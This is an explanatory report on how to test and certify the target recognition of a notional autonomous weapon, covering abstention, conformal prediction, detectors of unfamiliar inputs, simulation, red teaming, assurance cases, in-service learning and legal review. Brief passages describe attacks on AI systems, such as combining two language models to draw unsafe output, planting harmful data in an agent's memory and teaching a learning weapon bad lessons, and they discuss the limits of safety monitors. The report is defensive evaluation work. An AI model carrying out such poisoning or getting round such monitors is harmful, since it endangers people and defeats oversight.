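*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier proofs that no method can guarantee good performance under every possible shift in conditions while always committing to an action. A method must either rely on an assumption about the shift or sometimes decline to act, which is called abstention. Normally, a system that abstains hands the case to a person. When a weapon operates alone, no one is available to take the case, so the weapon has to hold its fire.

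*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how to put a statistical guarantee on the error rate of a classifier that can abstain. Gogulapati took a frozen image classifier that was right 92.9 per cent of the time and set aside 1,000 labelled images for choosing a confidence threshold. For each candidate threshold, he counted the errors among the images the system would accept and calculated a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate. He made the bound stricter to allow for the 315 rules he was comparing, then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping the bound below 5 per cent. On new images, the best method accepted 84.8 per cent and was wrong on 2.05 per cent of those. With only 250 labelled images, some methods could not certify any threshold.

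A weapon would need far more data. With the same correction for 315 rules, certifying an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 87,500 accepted images without an error, nearly three times as many as for a single threshold fixed in advance. The guarantee also holds only if future images come from the same population as the labelled ones. Gogulapati did not test his system under distribution shift, despite the paper's name.

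*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers under changed conditions, using artificial data and cancer images from a hospital system that was absent from the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers' choices of which cases to decline no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, and they became "over-confidently wrong". One common kind of recalibration did not improve those choices, because it changes the confidence scores but mostly preserves their order. A system that declines its least confident cases therefore still declines nearly the same ones.

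*Certify or Refuse* (2026) extends the guarantee to covariate shifts in which images keep their meaning and no kind of image becomes more common by more than a stated factor. Reweighting needs the same limit on its weights. The procedure issues no certificate if the evidence is too weak or if the system abstains on everything.

For the notional weapon, evaluators should count every target on which it abstains as a miss. If the weapon holds its fire on half of the armoured vehicles because of snow, it fails the requirement to find 80 per cent of them, even if it makes no false engagements. Missing those vehicles is still better than attacking buses, and it gives the commander a reason to withdraw the weapon.

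### Conformal prediction

A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It might return "armoured vehicle" alone for a clear image and "armoured vehicle or harvester" for a doubtful one. A force could then permit an attack only when the set contains nothing but "armoured vehicle".

To build such a predictor with 95 per cent coverage, engineers might take 999 labelled images that the model did not train on and score how badly the correct label fits each one. They sort the scores from best fit to worst and note the 950th. For a new image, the set includes every label that scores at least as well as the 950th. If the new image is drawn in the same way as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. The set therefore contains the correct label at least 95 per cent of the time, however good or bad the model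 is.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the same images would be equally likely to arrive in any order. June images followed by a January image are not exchangeable if the January image has snow in it.

Even without a shift, the sets could leave out the correct label for every armoured ambulance and still meet the 95 per cent guarantee, because it is an average over all objects. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee did not hold for individual groups of classes, and that it failed when researchers changed how common the classes were. Limiting the share of sets that omit the correct label to 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 labelled images, because with fewer, every set would have to contain every label.

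New labelled images from each place can restore the guarantee there. When there is no time to collect them, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) recommends using unlabelled images to estimate how much coverage has been lost in the shift and then to reduce that loss. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a minimum level of coverage in the new place from the classifier's performance in the old one. To do this, they have to assume a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed. In their experiments, their method recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets, so a weapon that needs a single label before firing would fire less often.

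In *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, Fang (2026) proves that no method with bounded prediction sets can guarantee the reliability of each prediction under unknown shifts. The method must choose a set before the outcome is known, and a sudden change can make that set almost certain to miss. However, a method can control its average miss rate over time by making its sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. Fang adds a safety margin so that, with high probability, the average stays below the target at every moment.

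Such averages suit an electricity company, which soon learns how much power its customers used. A weapon's operators may never learn what it destroyed, so they can't correct the method when it misses. An average can also hide a disaster, because a limit of 1 per cent over 1,000 predictions allows ten misses in a row on one afternoon.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is a detector that recognises when an image is unlike the training data and stops the weapon from acting on it. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement for this detector, such as how many unfamiliar inputs it must catch and how many false alarms it may raise.

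Common detectors flag an image as unfamiliar when the model's confidence is low, or when its internal description of the image is far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither test measures whether an image is unfamiliar. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training task had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network's internal descriptions of the two overlapped. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Similarly, a model that has learned to separate tanks from cars by their size and tracks may describe a tracked excavator much as it describes a tank, leaving the detector no basis for flagging the excavator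 as new.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn, in general, to detect unfamiliar inputs when these can overlap with familiar ones. For example, a system cannot detect that an armoured ambulance is unfamiliar if it looks exactly like a familiar troop carrier from above. They also prove that detection can be impossible even when the two kinds of input never overlap, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

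Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result for inputs that never overlap. They show that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the algorithm can use any number of training examples, because any finite set of images fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar images. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two. The algorithm can then accept any image within that distance of a training example and reject the rest, and with more examples it wrongly rejects fewer familiar images.

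These proofs concern detectors that must handle a very wide range of unfamiliar inputs, so they don't rule out a detector that works well on one particular kind. A detector could well stop a weapon trained over farmland from acting on pictures of a harbour. But the theory offers the least assurance about civilian and medical vehicles that closely resemble targets, which are the most dangerous case. Evaluators should therefore test a detector on lookalikes kept out of the training data, because success with obviously strange images proves little about how it will handle lookalikes.

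### An enemy who adapts

Evaluators can estimate a weapon's average error rate over a winter by measuring its error rate with and without snow, then weighting the two by how many days of snow the district usually has. This works because the weather doesn't depend on how the weapon performs. But an enemy can find out where the weapon fails and create those conditions deliberately. How often a condition occurs then depends on the system's own errors, so past frequencies no longer predict future ones.

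The mix of targets can change even if the enemy does nothing, because the weapons remove the targets that the system finds most easily. Suppose 95 of 100 armoured vehicles look ordinary and 5 have unusual camouflage. The system misses 10 per cent of the ordinary ones and 90 per cent of the camouflaged ones, so it misses 14 of the 100 on its first pass. If the weapons destroy every vehicle that the system finds, about 9.5 ordinary and 4.5 camouflaged vehicles remain. The overall miss rate of 14 per cent was correct for the original mix, but on a second pass, with the same error rate for each type, the system misses 36 per cent of the remaining vehicles. If the crews of the 'camouflaged' vehicles notice what saved them and the others copy it, the miss rate approaches 90 per cent.

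An enemy that adapts undermines all of the statistical remedies. Reweighting requires knowing how common each appearance will be, and the enemy can choose one that the test never included. Exchangeability fails because the enemy changes how its vehicles look in response to earlier attacks. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not help either, since good camouflage makes a tank look like something familiar. Camouflage mainly causes misses, but an enemy might also try to provoke attacks on the wrong objects, which would waste weapons and discredit the force that fired them. Because every copy of a frozen model makes the same mistakes, a trick that works against one weapon will probably work against every other weapon that uses the model.

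Methods for testing against such an enemy are less developed than those for weather. *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022), a Pentagon-funded paper, described frameworks for testing learning systems as nascent. It named changed conditions and enemy actions as two things evaluators still had to learn to quantify. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense still warns that the performance of opaque AI components is unknown in untested scenarios. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* suggests that forces may sometimes have to update their software within hours to keep up with enemy deception, which leaves little time for a new test.

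One partial answer is to set a limit for each category instead of for the average. In the earlier example, heavy vehicles had the highest error rate, 0.055 per cent, or about 1 in 1,800. The overall false-positive rate can't rise above that, no matter how an enemy or a change of season alters the mix of cars and heavy vehicles. To guarantee 1 in 10,000 for any mix, the system would have to meet that limit even when tested only on heavy vehicles. This requires a lot of testing, because each category needs its own full set of tests. Separate limits also protect only against changes in how common the listed categories are, and an enemy can invent an appearance that belongs to none of them.

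Some manufacturers respond by limiting what the system does. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective against massed offensives, in which vehicles are not hidden, and his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. A force could limit an independent weapon to such offensives, but someone would have to confirm before each mission that the enemy had not begun to hide its vehicles.

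## Combining simulation, field trials and hostile testing

Recorded images test only the recognition model. In flight, the model's label for an object also affects the weapon's next move. The weapon may turn towards the object, see it from a new angle and label it again. Evaluators have to test that behaviour in a simulator or in the air. The Department of Defense advises alternating between the two, using large numbers of simulated runs to cover many situations and a few realistic trials to check the simulated results.

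### What simulation adds

A simulator for the notional weapon needs models of the ground, the weather, the vehicles, both sensors and the drone's flight. It feeds computed images to the weapon's real software, which steers the simulated drone, and the drone's new position determines the next image. Testers can stage events that would be dangerous or slow to arrange in the field, such as a bus overtaking a column of tanks. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes how the US Army models its vehicle test ranges digitally. The Army can then repeat a test far more often than on the physical range, and in weather that may not occur on the day of a field test.

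Simulators are expensive, even though each run is cheap. GAO cites a finding that the price of digital tools keeps some programmes from using them, and testers usually depend on those programmes for funding. Speed can also be a problem, because some autonomous software runs properly only in real time. Simulating 1,000 missions of 30 minutes each would then occupy one computer for about three weeks.

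Developers also use simulators for training. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that real flight data are scarce, costly and often classified. The more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match the real ones, the more of the learned behaviour carries over to real flight.

### Checking the simulator

Testers validate a simulator by recreating real trials in it. They record each vehicle's position, the weather and the drone's path, run the same frozen model on the simulated images, and compare the results with those from the real flight.

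A simulator should reproduce which scenes the model gets wrong, as well as its error rate. Suppose testers recreate 200 real scenes in simulation, and the model gets 10 of the real images and 10 of the simulated ones wrong, but it gets only 2 scenes wrong in both versions. The error rates match, but the simulator is poor at showing which scenes are hard, so testers can't use it to decide where the weapon may operate.

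The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of real and simulated results as well as their averages. Suppose the notional weapon attacks when an object's score for "armoured vehicle" exceeds 0.65, and buses score 0.20 on average in both the real and the simulated images. If the real scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.15, the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve about 1 bus in 740 exceeds it. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the threshold is nine standard deviations above the average, and virtually no simulated bus exceeds it. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the 1 in 740 is rough, but scoring a few dozen buses would reveal the difference in spread.

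Engineers usually adjust a simulator until it reproduces the trials they have, so testers need to keep some trials back for the final comparison. Even then, 300 error-free flights can't confirm a simulated error rate of 1 in 10,000, because they rule out only rates above about 1 in 100.

### Searching for rare failures

Most random simulated runs test easy scenes, so a directed search is used to find hard ones. The program starts with widely spaced settings for conditions such as sun angle, height and smoke, identifies where the model's output changes sharply, and tries more settings nearby. The Department of Defense recommends such searches for choosing where to hold live tests, but they do not give an error rate. Finding 40 failures in 2,000 runs does not mean a 2 per cent failure rate in use, because the search was designed to find failures.

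Importance sampling can turn deliberately difficult tests into a rate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting scene *x* in use and *q*(*x*) the probability that the testers choose it. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the system mislabels the scene and 0 if it does not. After *n* runs, the estimated error rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *e*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

The weights are the same as those used to reweight old test results, but here the testers choose the mix of scenes before running the test.

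Suppose a directed search has shown that the system sometimes mislabels buses half hidden by smoke. These buses make up 1 in 1,000 non-targets, and the system mislabels 5 per cent of them, which adds 1 in 20,000 to the false-positive rate. In 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would see about ten smoky buses and have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no errors among them. If they use smoky buses in half of the runs instead, they get about 250 errors. They then weight each error by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, to correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/10,000, which is 1 in 20,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

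Testers can use fewer runs only for the smoky buses. If the other 5,000 runs contain no errors, testers can conclude only that the error rate for everything else is probably below about 1 in 1,700, so they still need the full number of ordinary runs. They also need to know how common smoke will be, and an enemy can change that.

### Errors that the simulator shares with the model

Suppose a developer measures parked buses with cold engines, and uses the measurements both to train the model and to build the simulator. On the road the engines are hot, and some buses look like armoured carriers in infrared. Neither the training data nor the simulator includes buses with hot engines.

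If every simulated bus has a cold engine, simulation cannot show how the system handles buses with hot engines. If 1 per cent of real non-targets are buses with hot engines and the system mislabels 10 per cent of them as targets, its false-positive rate is at least 1 in 1,000. A million error-free simulated runs would nevertheless appear to support a rate below 1 in 330,000. Another million would reduce only the statistical uncertainty about the simulated cases. A second simulator would help only if its builders took their own measurements.

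Tests with real objects can reveal the error quickly if testers think of the right ones. Testers who show the system random non-targets need about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it mislabel a hot bus. If they show it different hot buses instead, they need 29 for the same chance.

### Live trials

In a mixed trial, some of the equipment is real and some is simulated. The notional drone could fly over an empty range while a computer simulates the vehicles its sensors detect. This tests the airframe, the navigation and the code that keeps the weapon inside its area, without endangering anyone on the ground. It adds little evidence about target recognition, because the images are still simulated. Connecting the real and simulated parts is also difficult. The Department of Defense suggests starting with mostly simulated parts and replacing them with real ones as the system matures.

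A range trial adds real haze, dust, vibration and heat. Testers can put the weapon's sensors on a small, reusable aircraft to avoid using up a weapon on every flight. The aircraft's speed and vibration differ from the weapon's, so some trials still need the weapon itself. The main weakness of range trials is lack of variety, since a range may have only a dozen vehicles on familiar ground.

Testers can work out whether another trial is worth its cost. *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) calculates the value of a physical test when an expert doubts a simulation's result. Suppose a simulator shows that the notional weapon ignores burnt-out buses, but an analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong. Fielding the weapon gains 10 units of value if it works and loses 40 if it does not. Without a trial, fielding it has an expected value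 of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −5, so the force should leave it in store. A conclusive trial would let the force field the weapon only if it works, which is worth 7 units on average. If the analyst's doubt were 1 per cent, the force would field the weapon even without a trial, and the same trial would be worth only 0.4 units.

### Teams who try to make the system fail

In hostile testing, or red teaming, a separate group tries to make the system fail. The group can question assumptions that the developers built into both the model and the simulator, and so might ask about hot engines, for example. Its members need to know how the system works and need time to try several approaches. The Department of Defense warns that the group's own assumptions about an enemy may also be wrong.

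The team's job should cross the usual boundaries between specialists. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passes a security review and a mechanical safety review. The security team checks for familiar software weaknesses and the safety board checks the machinery, but neither checks whether a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously.

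Like a directed search, a red team finds failures but does not measure their rate. Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found about half of all weaknesses, its 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the obscure ones.

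### The X-62A flights

The best-documented case of moving learned control software from a simulator to a real aircraft is the American X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In a simulator in August 2020, a program flying an F-16 beat an experienced pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 four organisations flew their software on the real jet against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. DARPA reported no major problems, but some differences from the simulated results.

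Shield AI (2025), one of the developers, gives an example of such a difference. Pilots found that the software closed in too aggressively for a gun shot and suggested tying the closing speed to the distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added this limit to the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety in later tests but gives no figures. This is a manufacturer's account, but it shows how a pilot could notice a fault that engineers had not found in the simulator.

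The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The later flights included dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Changing the software this way is good for developing a system, but it means an evaluator can't treat the flights as 21 tests of one system.

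These flights tested how the software flew the aircraft, not how it chose targets. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observed that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that software using an infrared search pod has since carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, which were announced in August 2026. The aircraft guided itself into position against a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). If all 27 intercepts succeeded and were independent, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 10. However, finding and following a jet that the testers have sent up is a different task from deciding whether an unknown aircraft is a fighter or an airliner.

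The X-62A also carried a safety monitor that overrides commands that would break flight limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the monitor passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Fourteen successes are only enough to support a failure rate below about 1 in 5, although mathematical analysis of the monitor can add to that evidence. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the rest of a system when a validated monitor can stop unacceptable decisions. In a targeting system, a monitor can do this only for limits that simple code can check, such as the boundary of the operating area, and not for the labels the system assigns to objects.

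### An assurance case for the notional weapon

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Kapusta and colleagues propose the top-level claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. For the notional weapon, the draft standard sets the limit on risk at one mission in 1,000 ending in a false engagement.

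That standard allowed up to 1,000 other objects for each target. If the weapon examined 1,000 non-targets on a mission, and wrong labels could account for half of the permitted risk, its false-positive rate would have to be below 1 in 2 million. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 6 million independent images. A narrower claim is easier to support. Suppose commanders may launch only where reconnaissance has found no more than five objects other than armoured vehicles. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, wrong labels would then cause a false engagement on at most one mission in 2,000.

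| Sub-claim | Permitted false engagements per 10,000 missions | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon stays inside its area and hours | 1 | Mathematical proof of the boundary code, 30,000 simulated missions with navigation faults, range flights | Real jamming may cause faults that the simulator lacks |
| It rarely labels other objects as armoured vehicles | 5 | 29,956 independent test images without an error, data audit, hostile testing, reconnaissance | Objects in the area may differ from those in the test |
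| The armoured vehicles it attacks are lawful targets | 4 | Reconnaissance, reports on where friendly and medical vehicles are | The situation may change after launch |

The limits add up to 10 missions in 10,000, or one in 1,000. Testing each sub-claim at 95 per cent confidence is enough, because a weapon that exceeds the total must exceed at least one of the limits.

The pieces of evidence in each row serve different purposes. The proof covers every state of the boundary code but can't show that the navigation system reports the right position, so testers add simulated faults and real flights. Testers use the test images to measure the false-positive rate, and the audit and hostile testing to support the assumption that this rate will also apply in the field. The last column lists what the Department of Defense calls "defeaters", which are objections that would invalidate the argument if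 left unanswered.

The sub-claim with the least support is that the armoured vehicles are lawful targets. To show from records alone that this sub-claim meets its limit, a force would need about 7,500 comparable missions in which the weapon would not have attacked an ambulance, a friendly vehicle or a surrendering crew. The force is unlikely to have that many, and another million images of buses would not make up for them. A crew can also surrender after the reconnaissance aircraft has left. The force could shorten the time between reconnaissance and attack, which would reduce the risk by an unknown amount, or have a person approve each attack, in which case the weapon would no longer engage independently. On this evidence, the notional weapon does not meet its standard, even if its recognition model passes every test.

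### Narrow claims and broad claims

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent review of military testing methods, reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of system. It covers AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, choose their own information sources and use other software. The review extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. It argues that AI agents weaken all eight. Test results can therefore meet every formal requirement and still not justify conclusions about how the system will behave in the field.

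Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support broad claims about a whole system. They propose ten narrower claims that may be possible to support if the methods mature, for example that an agent is trustworthy in one defined role, or that software checks an agent's most serious actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out. They reviewed only public documents, and they inferred the problems from how agents work without running experiments.

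They excluded classical machine learning, which would include a frozen image classifier like the notional weapon's, so applying their work to targeting is an inference. Several of the assumptions are safer for such a weapon than for an agent. Its objective stays fixed, it connects to a known set of equipment and can't query a new database mid-mission, and it normally gives the same label when shown the same image twice.

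Other assumptions are as doubtful for the weapon as for an agent. One is that testers can sort possible situations into groups and test only a few examples from each. This is unsafe because a classifier may treat two similar vehicles differently. Another is that testers can specify the inputs in advance. The enemy partly controls what the weapon sees, although the weapon does not choose its information sources as an agent does.

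The review also questions whether tests of separate parts predict how the whole will behave. It cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, though attacking either model alone worked less than 3 per cent of the time. The notional weapon's parts interact more simply. Its recognition model may work well on steady pictures but do worse once the autopilot begins a steep dive. Evaluators should therefore test the complete weapon in flight as well as the recognition model on its own.

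The notional weapon works without an operator after launch, so the assumption that a human can step in to prevent harm does not hold. The remaining assumption is that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. Richard and colleagues consider this assumption fragile even for ordinary learned models, because the conditions around a model can change while its software stays the same.

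## When the system changes after approval

Evaluators test one version of a weapon under particular conditions. If the force then freezes the model, the test results become less relevant as the enemy, the season and the traffic change. Retraining can keep the model up to date, but the earlier results no longer describe it. The force can retrain periodically and test each update before installing it, or it can let the weapon go on learning in service.

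| | What changes | Evidence that survives | What needs new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Only the conditions of use | All of it, for the conditions tested | Performance in new conditions |
| Periodic tested updates | The model, on known dates | Checks of unchanged parts, such as the airframe and the boundary code | The whole recognition model, and the complete weapon in flight |
| In-service learning | The model, perhaps after every flight | Checks of parts that can't learn | The current model, again and again, and the way it learns |

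Even when the model's values are frozen, new camera software or a lower score threshold can have a large effect on what the weapon attacks. Richard and colleagues point out that regression testing, repeating old tests to check that nothing has got worse, normally follows a declared software release. If behaviour changes without a release, nobody repeats the tests. A frozen model can also need new tests when its operational environment changes, and Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to watch for changes that call for more testing.

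### Testing an update

In a scenario from a May 2025 symposium, described by the Lieber Institute at West Point, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the other side's sensors stop recognising them as military objectives. Engineers could retrain the model on pictures of tanks with tyres. The new model would find more tanks, but it might also mistake other things covered in tyres for tanks, such as silage heaps, which farmers in much of Europe cover with plastic sheets weighed down by old tyres.

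Evaluators can test for this side effect fairly quickly. Suppose silage heaps and similar objects make up 1 in 1,000 non-targets, and the force allows them to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall false-positive rate. The model may then mislabel at most 1 in 100 of them. If it makes no errors in 299 tests on different heaps, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it meets this limit.

Retraining can also have unexpected side effects. To look for them, evaluators can run the old and new models on the same recent images and have people inspect every image in which only the new model detects a target. The new false-positive rate can't exceed the old rate plus the share of non-targets that only the new model mislabels. If earlier tests put the old rate below 1 in 20,000, about 60,000 independent non-target images without a new false positive would show that the new rate is below 1 in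 10,000. This takes twice as many images as testing the new model alone, but people have to inspect only the images that the new model flags and the old one doesn't. The method works only if the old rate still holds in current conditions and neither model was trained on the images.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a gradual decline. If evaluators let each update raise the error rate by a tenth, the rate can more than double after eight updates. Evaluators should also compare each update with the version the force originally approved. They also need fresh test images from time to time, because each update they test on the same images has another chance to pass by luck.

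### How learning in service can fail

A system that keeps learning in service could avoid some of the delay between the appearance of a new disguise and an update. The Department of Defense expects that trustworthy systems of this kind could have significant advantages over static ones against an enemy that keeps changing its methods. It also warns that outdated or excessive testing could hold them back. It says the problems with such learning are not yet widespread.

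Its guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable, but testers would have to decide whether it was appropriate and check how the vehicle now handled other brown ground.

A model that learns from recent experience can also lose what it learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The Department of Defense warns that new lessons can eventually replace nearly all of a system's original training. Suppose a simple learner gives each new example 1 per cent of the total weight and reduces the weight of everything older to make room. After 300 examples, the original training keeps only about 5 per cent of the weight. Rare but important situations are the most likely to be forgotten. A weapon that encounters no armoured ambulances all summer may fail to recognise one in the autumn.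 Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing stored pictures of ambulances into the new examples, provided they know which rare cases to store.

Learning also requires correct labels, and in the field there may be nobody to supply them. A system that trains on its own labels as if they were correct can reinforce its mistakes. In the earlier example of a district with 20,000 objects, a system with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 correctly identified 19 armoured vehicles and mislabelled about 200 other objects as armoured vehicles. If it then trained on those detections, about nine in ten of them would show something else. Its confidence in the wrong labels would probably rise, so it might appear to be improving.

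Richard and colleagues describe a similar fault in a hypothetical command system that passes information from one watch to the next. The system does not mark which parts are observations and which are its own inferences, so the incoming officer can't tell how reliable the information is.

If every copy of a weapon learns from its own flights, the copies gradually diverge. Testing 500 copies against an error limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 15 million error-free tests, and the results would be out of date once the copies flew again. The force could keep the copies identical by pooling what they learn, but then a bad lesson from one copy would spread to all of them.

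An enemy that knew the weapon adapted could deliberately teach it such bad lessons, showing it misleading examples during a quiet period so that it made mistakes once the fighting resumed. A model that learns in service can acquire new weaknesses in addition to those an enemy could exploit in a frozen model. Richard and colleagues mention a form of hostile testing for AI agents in which testers plant harmful information in a system's memory and follow its effect on later decisions. Evaluators of a learning weapon would need a similar test, including examples that each change the model too little to attract attention.

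Much of the original evidence would still apply if the weapon attacked only when a frozen model and a second model that learns in service both labelled the object as a target. The second model could block attacks but not add any, so whatever it learned, the pair's false-positive rate couldn't exceed the frozen model's in the same conditions. But the weapon might miss more real targets, fly on and examine more buses, so false engagements per mission could still rise. This design also wouldn't solve the tyre problem, which requires the weapon to treat more objects as targets.

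### How slowly monitoring finds trouble

The force can monitor the weapon's results in combat and withdraw it if errors become more common. A standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. Suppose 1 per cent of engagements are normally false, and the evaluators want to know if the rate has doubled to 2 per cent. They keep a running score that starts at zero and never falls below it. Each false engagement adds ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.69, and each correct one adds ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.01. An alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 10,000, or about 9.2. This threshold guarantees an average of at least 10,000 engagements between false alarms.

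If the error rate really has doubled, the average gain per verified engagement is

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039.

The alarm therefore sounds after about 9.2/0.0039, or roughly 2,350, verified engagements, of which about 47 are false. This standard calculation is cautious because the threshold produces far fewer false alarms than the maximum it guarantees. If the evaluators lowered the threshold until false alarms actually occurred about once per 10,000 checks, they would detect the doubling after roughly 700 verified engagements.

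The delay depends heavily on the size of the change and on how rare errors were before it. The table uses the standard calculation, with a test designed for each change.

| Change in the share of false engagements | Verified engagements before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | about 64 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,350 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,800 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | about 238,000 |

The notional weapon's standard allows a false engagement in one mission in 1,000, so the third row applies if evaluators count missions. At ten missions a day, they would take about six and a half years to notice that the rate had doubled, even if they verified every outcome. Monitoring is therefore good at detecting a collapse in performance but poor at confirming that a very safe weapon has remained so.

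### Why combat outcomes are seldom verified

To verify an engagement, someone has to establish what the weapon hit and whether it was a lawful target. The weapon's camera may have sent back no pictures, because weapons that need no operator are used partly for situations where jamming cuts the radio link. Fire can destroy the details that distinguish one vehicle from another, and the wreck may lie in enemy-held territory. The force could send a second drone to look, but that drone might be shot down or needed elsewhere. Even a clear picture of a burnt-out armoured vehicle doesn't show whether its crew was trying to surrender.

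By the standard calculation, a force that can verify only one engagement in ten needs about 23,500 engagements to detect a rise in the false-engagement rate from 1 to 2 per cent. About 470 of those engagements would be false.

The verified cases may also be unrepresentative. A tank that explodes on an open road is easy to confirm, whereas a strike on a shed or a civilian lorry behind enemy lines may never be checked. If the force verifies 40 per cent of correct engagements but only 10 per cent of false ones, its records will show an error rate of about 0.5 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. Evaluators who compared that figure with the 1 per cent measured in testing would conclude that the weapon had improved. To avoid this, the force could choose at random which engagements to investigate, and count those it can't resolve as unknown instead of assuming they were correct.

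Changes in the model itself are easier to detect. Evaluators can run it on a fixed set of labelled images after every flight, which could expose severe forgetting within minutes. But this test can't show that the enemy has started to use tyres, because the images stay the same.

An alarm also doesn't show what went wrong. Richard and colleagues suggest recording a system's inputs so that testers can replay an earlier run and change one item at a time. For the notional weapon, engineers could run the same pictures through successive versions to find which update introduced the error. If the force went back to an earlier version, it would also lose useful things the weapon had learned since, such as how to recognise tanks with tyres.

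### The legal duty to review weapons

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new or changed weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, South Korea and Britain, but the United States, Israel and India are not. According to the Lieber Institute, Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol. But the United States was reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and Pentagon policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. The protocol does not prescribe a review procedure, and only a handful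 of states are known to conduct reviews.

American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. For a rifle, the answers rarely change after the review. Whether an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate depends partly on how well it recognises targets, so an update that changes its error rates can undermine the legal opinion. Reviewers of autonomous weapons may also have to consider the law of targeting, including distinction, which they normally leave to the people who use the weapon.

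### When a change calls for a new review

According to Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, a weapon can become legally new if a software update changes how it selects targets, or if it is used in a different environment or against a different class of target. How much has to change is unsettled. The barristers advise manufacturers to record what each release changes so that a state can repeat its review quickly. They are offering paid advice on the subject, but such records would also help evaluators.

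The US Army's rule is somewhat more definite. The Lieber Institute explains that if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid. The Army's central legal office must then review the weapon again.

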